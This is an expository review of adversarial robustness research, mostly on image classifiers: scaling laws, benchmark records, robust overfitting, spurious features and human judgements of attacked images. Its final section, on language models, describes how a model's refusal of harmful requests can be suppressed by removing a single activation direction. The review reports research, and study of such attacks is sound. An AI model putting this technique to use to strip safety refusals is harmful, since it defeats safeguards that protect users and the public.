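The public ranking RobustBench includes several groups of networks that differ in size but share a training method. The table shows their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8. The figures come from two 2021 papers, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which added 1 million synthetic images to the training data, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, which added 100 million. The parameter counts are approximate.

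| Network | Parameters | With 1 million synthetic images | With 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.2% | 66.1% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 million | 64.6% | – |

In both columns, 24 times as many parameters raised robust accuracy by about 7.5 points. Clean accuracy rose much less, from 87.4% to 88.7% with 100 million synthetic images. Bubeck and Sellke cite earlier studies in which size also helped robustness more than clean accuracy. The gains also shrank as networks grew, and the largest network in the table was only 0.4 points better than one with two thirds as many parameters.

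Size seems to help less when data is scarce. RobustBench lists two networks trained with a method called LAS-AT on only the original 50,000 images. The larger one has about six times as many parameters, but its robust accuracy is only slightly higher (57.6%, compared with 56.3%).

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data together. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generators of different quality, and in nearly all runs the network saw each image only once. The researchers then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

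**loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation was to increase network size and the number of training images at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about three times as large and be trained on about three times as many images. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation spent on it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and robust accuracy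 rose from 70.7% to 71.6%.

A network trained with more computation reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. It has roughly 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes of the shallower networks in the same study.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The best network took more than 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the fitted curve across a nearly billionfold increase in computation. It also assumes that training methods and architectures don't improve.

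### Can people classify the attacked images?

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network had misclassified. The people classified about 64% of these images correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. The people did clearly better on the same images before the attack.

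The researchers then assumed that people would also correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. That gives an average human accuracy of 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

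This is good evidence that a budget of 8 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 images show, at least when the attack targets a robust network. The match between the two figures near 90% is less convincing. The human estimate couldn't have been below 73.7%, because every image the network got right was counted as right for people too. The estimate also depends on images designed to fool one network, not people, and attacks on another network would produce different images.

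### Recent records

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen much since 2017, when Mądry's group released a network that now scores 44.0% on RobustBench. In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first, with 73.7%. The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds an operation to that network. It scores 75.3% against AutoAttack alone, but a better-adapted attack lowers this to 73.1%.

A vision transformer that isn't on the list did better under AutoAttack than the network in first place. It reached 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and is about the size of the 267-million-parameter WideResNet (Wu, Song and colleagues, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). The researchers also tested the effects of a larger network and longer training separately. ViT-L/2 has about three times as many parameters as ViT-B/2, and a pass here means 50,000 images, so 2,000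 passes is 100 million.

| Network | Passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.9% | 72.5% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Tripling the network's size added 0.9 points, and tripling the training time added 1.2. The choice of training images mattered far more. When trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, ViT-B/2 had 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images came from a pool of 50 million synthetic ones, the same network reached 73.8% with the same number of passes.

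The largest step on ImageNet came from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), who adversarially trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Until then, the largest adversarially trained networks had about 200 million parameters. To limit the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a weak attack, then finished with a much shorter period on full-sized images with a stronger attack. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy under an l-infinity budget of 4, 11.4 points above the previous record. It also did better than earlier l-infinity-trained models against l2 and l1 attacks, which it had never trained on.

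That gain came from about five times as many parameters and hundreds of times as many images, so it doesn't show how much network size contributed. The models released with *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* allow a fairer comparison. A network with about 630 million parameters, trained on the same data for the same time, reached 69.8% robust accuracy and the same 83.9% clean accuracy. The larger network's extra parameters added 1.2 points of robust accuracy.

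The ImageNet record may have changed since 2024, but researchers still work with much smaller robust networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four high-performing robust networks, including a vision transformer with 87 million parameters and 49.7% robust accuracy.

The billion-parameter network has a tenth of the lowest number of parameters that Bubeck and Sellke thought a good robust model would need, but it still fails on 29% of images when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 4 out of 255. Whether it counts against their estimate depends on how robust a model must be to qualify as good.

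### Networks that never trained on attacks

The law applies to any network that fits noisy data, whether or not it was trained adversarially. Von Berg and colleagues proved the version for classifiers in *The Price of Robustness*. They also measured how stability, the average distance to the decision boundary, changes with width in networks trained without adversarial training. They used fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units, and some convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained each network until it classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, then attacked test images with increasingly large l2 perturbations and recorded the smallest one that changed each image's classification.

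Stability generally rose with width before levelling off. In the eight-layer MNIST networks, however, stability first fell as width increased from the narrowest. The researchers traced this drop to training time. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data and the widest only two, and extra passes push the decision boundary away from the images even when the network already classifies them correctly. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout.

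These networks come closer to the law's conditions than the record holders do. The fully connected ones classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so they had clearly memorised much of their training data. However, the researchers compared only the direction of the trend with their theory. For the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks, the theorem's limit on stability rises about fivefold between widths of 256 and 2,048, but either a 10% rise or a tenfold rise in the measurements would match that direction.

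They also tried artificial data from a normal distribution. When they increased its variance, which makes smooth functions vary more across the data, stability followed width less closely. This supports the law's explanation more directly than the image results do, because the proof depends on isoperimetry.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 published vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are altered. Ten times as many parameters lowered this rate by 13.4 percentage points on average, and ten times as many training images lowered it by 3.2.

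Larger models usually train on more data, so each of these figures includes some of the other effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, ten times as many parameters lowered the rate by 12.5 points and ten times as much data by only 0.5. This fit still doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in architecture, training method and data quality. The best results came from DINOv2 models, which trained on 142 million carefully selected images and beat models trained on over a hundred times as many.

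This study also uses the word "attack" differently. Its attacks included colour shifts, geometric shapes laid over the picture, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of the objects. Many of these changes were easy to see, and the study did not use the models' gradients to search for the worst change. A model can handle all of them well and still fail under PGD. The ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

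In one of their own experiments, training greatly improved a network's robustness without adding parameters. They retrained a ResNet-50 on images overlaid with geometric shapes, and it came close to human accuracy on images with similar shapes. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even when the shapes were faint. The improvement didn't carry over to shapes in new colours.

### Language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling trends in language model robustness* that size alone doesn't reliably make language models more robust either. But adversarial training was more sample-efficient in larger models, which needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness. Each example takes more computation in a larger model, so this doesn't necessarily reduce the total computation.

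According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary of the study, extra computation currently helps an attacker more than extra adversarial training helps a defender whose model stays the same size. Larger models gained more from the training, so the balance might eventually shift towards the defender. These attacks change text, which has no natural equivalent of changing each pixel slightly. The results are therefore relevant to whether size helps adversarial training in general, but barely relevant to the law of robustness.

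### Do these experiments test the law?

In most of the image experiments, larger networks were more robust, which agrees with the law in direction. But larger networks also do better at most tasks, including ones where smoothness doesn't matter. Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training, so it may simply need more capacity. Robust accuracy improved more than clean accuracy as networks grew, but that fits this explanation as well as it fits the law.

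Adding training images produced some of the largest gains in robustness, which the law alone cannot explain. For a network of fixed size that fits noisy labels, the lower limit of √(nd/p) on the Lipschitz constant rises with the number of examples, n. If this limit were what held robustness back, more images should have made networks less robust.

This doesn't refute the law, because the networks with the most data probably fall outside it. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network trained on 300 million synthetic images. Even if the images' effective dimension is only 15, fitting noise in all of them smoothly would take about 4.5 billion parameters, 12 times as many as the network has. But the network saw each image only once or twice, so it had little chance to memorise wrong labels. The extra images probably helped by preventing memorisation, so the network didn't need the parameters that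 the law requires for fitting noise smoothly.

A real test of the law would have to make networks memorise a known amount of noise. Researchers could give a fixed share of images random labels, train networks of many sizes until they fit those labels, and estimate each network's Lipschitz constant (its maximum steepness). They could then vary the number of images and their effective dimension separately. If the law holds, the size needed for a given smoothness should grow in proportion to both. Bubeck and colleagues and Shmalo did parts of this with small two-layer networks and random inputs. The large image studies varied size and data, but didn't control the noise or measure the Lipschitz constant.

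## What does the constraint leave free?

Adversarial training restricts a network's function only within the perturbation budget of each training image. For CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8, those regions together cover less than one part in 10³⁶⁰⁰ of all possible images. The objective also treats the correct label as constant within each region, and it doesn't specify which features the network must use to keep its answer steady there.

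### New images

A network can become more robust on its training images while becoming less robust on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and tested it with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, soon after the 100th pass through the data, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. After that, the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing, but robust test accuracy fell to 48.6%. In ordinary training, test performance usually keeps improving.

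| Images | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity, 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test images to choose the best point in training. The final ImageNet figure fluctuated widely. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, the decline is gradual and also affects training with multi-step attacks.

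The simplest remedy is to stop training early. This let plain adversarial training match the published result for TRADES, which researchers had considered a substantial improvement over it. Rice and colleagues also found that changing the network's size didn't prevent the decline. Weight penalties and most data augmentation worked no better than early stopping, but adding unlabelled images sometimes worked better.

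*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* attributes the decline to the loss of features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. But they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car, which keeps the training loss above zero. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

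To measure this, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* calculates how much each value in the last layer contributes to the correct class's score, averages these contributions for each class, and adds up the similarities between classes. The total can't exceed 90.

| Training budget | Shared features, best and final | Robust accuracy, best and final |
|---|---|---|
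| 8 | 25.6, 9.0 | 47.8%, 42.5% |
| 12 | 18.9, 8.7 | 38.7%, 34.1% |
| 16 | 17.5, 8.4 | 31.3%, 28.1% |

The paper argues that very large budgets reduce robust overfitting because the network learns fewer shared features in the first place. The drop in accuracy shrinks in percentage points, but it is 10–12% of the best accuracy in every row.

The paper also proves, for a simple linear model, that a large enough budget makes training ignore shared features even though using them would improve robust accuracy. But the proof assumes unlimited data, which makes the training and test losses the same, so it can't explain why the test loss rises while the training loss falls. Memorising individual training images could produce that pattern, and might also displace the shared features.

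Other researchers start from the shape of the training loss. A slight change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to a different place, so the gradient can change abruptly. *PRBench* (2025) describes a 2022 analysis in which this lack of smoothness adds a term to the gap between training and test error. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) derives an upper limit on this gap that grows with the perturbation budget and the number of training steps. This fits the observed decline, but it covers only convex losses, such as those of linear classifiers.

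Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that there are large networks with almost no training error under attack that still do well on attacked test data, if the classes are well separated and the perturbation budget is suitable. Their proof doesn't show that training finds such networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) shows that it can, in a two-layer model, when the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbations.

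Robustness can also weaken on new classes. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) studied vision-language models in which adversarial training adjusts only a learned prompt. The loss under attack was higher for new classes than for the training classes at every learning rate and training length tested. With the paper's improved method, robust accuracy was 27.5% on the training classes and 15.7% on new ones. Clean accuracy also fell, from 60.0% to 39.0%, so most of the gap in robust accuracy comes from the new classes being harder to recognise even without an attack.

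### Other kinds of perturbation

A model can lose most of its robustness just beyond the perturbation budget it was trained with. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a digit classifier trained with a budget of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. Scionis and colleagues recommend measuring robust accuracy across a range of budgets, since one model can be better at small budgets and another at large ones. When they varied the l-infinity budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking.

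Adversarial training under one norm can also leave a network vulnerable to attacks under another. Training with an l-infinity budget of 8 never perturbs a pixel value by more than 8, so nothing in the objective limits the network's response when an l1 attack changes a few pixel values by 100. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 models with l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks and found them weakest against l1. The paper reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness, but it is inconsistent about what this figure measures, so the figure is only a rough guide.

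Attacks that don't fit any of these norms are harder still to defend against. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial distortions and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. The models had reasonable accuracy on average, but in the worst case they all did worse than random guessing. A single very damaging attack is enough to produce that result, so the training may still have helped against the others.

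The choice of training norm also matters. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) found that l-infinity training carried over poorly to other attacks and that l2 training was a better starting point. Training against both norms together added little.

Some pretrained networks do much better. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* adversarially retrained 40 pretrained networks with an l-infinity budget of 4, then tested them on clean images, three kinds of norm-limited attack, and common corruptions such as snow, blur and compression. On two of the six datasets, the best networks kept more than 80% accuracy in all five tests. Networks that ranked highly in one test also tended to rank highly in the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. But a network with better pretraining would probably do better in every test, so the correlation doesn't show that l-infinity training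 itself protected against the other changes.

The evidence conflicts on whether adversarial training improves accuracy on images with common corruptions. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard ones. Accuracy on corrupted images was a roughly constant fraction of clean accuracy, so the robust networks, which had lower clean accuracy, gained no advantage. In Mouton and colleagues' medical tasks, however, robust networks usually did better on altered images.

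Training on one corruption doesn't necessarily help with another either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that training on blurred images made almost no difference on noisy ones, and vice versa. Despite its title, that study used ordinary corruptions instead of worst-case perturbations.

### Stable features that are wrong

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, but a robust feature can still be unreliable. If most photographs of ducks show water, a network can recognise ducks by the water, which a small perturbation can't easily remove. Moayeri and colleagues call such features spurious, and those that determine the answer core. They showed that adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on spurious features.

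Their theory uses a linear model that predicts a number. For each example,

**worst-case squared error = (|error without an attack| + ε × dual norm of the weights)²**

Suppose the correct answer always equals the core feature, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The spurious feature equals the core feature plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table gives the average squared error with a budget of 0.5. In the last column, the spurious feature's values are five times as large, so the model needs only a fifth of the weight to use it.

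| Features used | No attack | l2 attack | l-infinity attack | l-infinity attack, larger spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both equally | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Spurious only | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

Without an attack, the spurious feature doesn't help the model. Under an l2 attack, using both features is better because the attacker has to split the budget between them. An l-infinity attacker can change both features by the full budget, so spreading the weight doesn't help. But if the spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature, the same attack shifts a prediction based on the spurious feature by only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a prediction based on the core feature. The model then does best by ignoring the core feature.

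This makes the model fragile in a different way. If the spurious feature kept its usual spread but became unrelated to the answer, the spurious-only model's error without an attack would rise from 0.04 to about 2.0, while the core-only model's would stay at 0.

Moayeri and colleagues found a similar pattern in their ImageNet networks, ten trained with l2 budgets and ten with l-infinity budgets. In one test, they gave each object a new background, either from another image of the same class or from a random class. The random-class backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for one trained with an l2 budget of 5. Nine of the ten l2 networks lost more accuracy than the standard networks, but only five of the ten l-infinity networks did.

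They also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. The robust networks' accuracy fell further on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. Since this didn't happen with corrupted images, which keep their usual backgrounds, the researchers attribute the extra drop to objects appearing outside their usual settings.

The evidence is strongest for l2 training, as the theory predicts, but lower accuracy may explain part of the effect. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites one study in which more accurate models relied less on backgrounds, and another in which the training data affected reliance on spurious features more than the training method did.

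### Changes that should alter the answer

A perturbation within the budget can also change what an image shows. A robust network then keeps its original answer, which is now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues produced such images from handwritten digits. For each digit, their algorithm found the most similar training image of a different class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it within the budget. Forty people then labelled the results.

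| Allowed change | At least 70% of people agreed on a new label | Standard network agreed with people | Robust network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| A few pixels (26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 56% |

The last two columns cover only images whose most common label had changed, at most a few dozen per row. The robust network's training budget was 0.3, so only the first row tests it within that budget. In a further experiment, networks agreed with people less often as the training budget grew, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than a standard network did.

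A mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent this. One published network had a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit to make them look like other digits, and the network's labels matched people's on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when people no longer thought that label fit the image.

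In the standard digit collection, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and is hard for a perturbation to change. A network can use it to be very robust without recognising the shape of an 8. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the test set contains few borderline digits. Training on shifted and rotated digits made robust networks agree with people more often, but still less often than a standard network did.

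A smaller budget can't fully solve this, because pixel distance doesn't match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, yet random noise with the same l2 length was barely visible. They also proved that finding a distance measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images show that the problem already arises on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8.

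### Images that only a network confuses

The objective limits how the network responds to small changes, but it doesn't stop the network from treating two very different images as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used the same kind of search as Engstrom and colleagues' inversion experiment, adjusting random noise until one layer's activations nearly matched those for a natural image, and called the result a model metamer. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

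Metamers from the last layers of standard networks mostly looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing when identifying what they showed. Metamers from five adversarially trained networks were significantly easier to recognise. Training on random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect, and neither did training that reduced a network's reliance on texture. This test on people supports Engstrom and colleagues' inversion results. Even so, people recognised the robust networks' late-layer metamers less reliably than natural images, so those networks were still insensitive to differences that matter to people.

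More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks that were about equally robust because of their architecture, and one had much more recognisable metamers. They conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself helps make metamers recognisable.

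The results were similar for networks that recognise spoken words. Adversarial training usually made their metamers easier to understand, and it helped more when the perturbations altered a model of the ear's response than when they altered the sound wave. Where the perturbations are applied therefore affects what the network learns to ignore.

### Perturbations inside language models

Howe and colleagues attacked language models by changing the text itself, where replacing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Attacks can instead perturb the numbers inside the model, either the embeddings (the vectors that represent pieces of the input text) or the activations in later layers. These perturbations can be small, but the result may not correspond to any text a user could type.

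In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas and Petrova (2025) studied how this training changes the way Llama 2 7B, an open language model, refuses harmful requests. Earlier work had found that refusal depends mainly on a single direction in a model's activations, so an attacker can suppress refusal by removing that direction. Abbas and Petrova compared three versions of the model: one with ordinary safety training, one trained against perturbed embeddings and one trained against perturbed activations.

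Training on perturbed activations concentrated the representation of refusal. The resulting model was more resistant to attacks that used a refusal direction taken from another model, but more vulnerable than the other two versions to attacks that used the model's own direction. Removing a whole direction is a different kind of change from the perturbations used in training, so this vulnerability resembles the poor transfer of robustness between norms in image classifiers.
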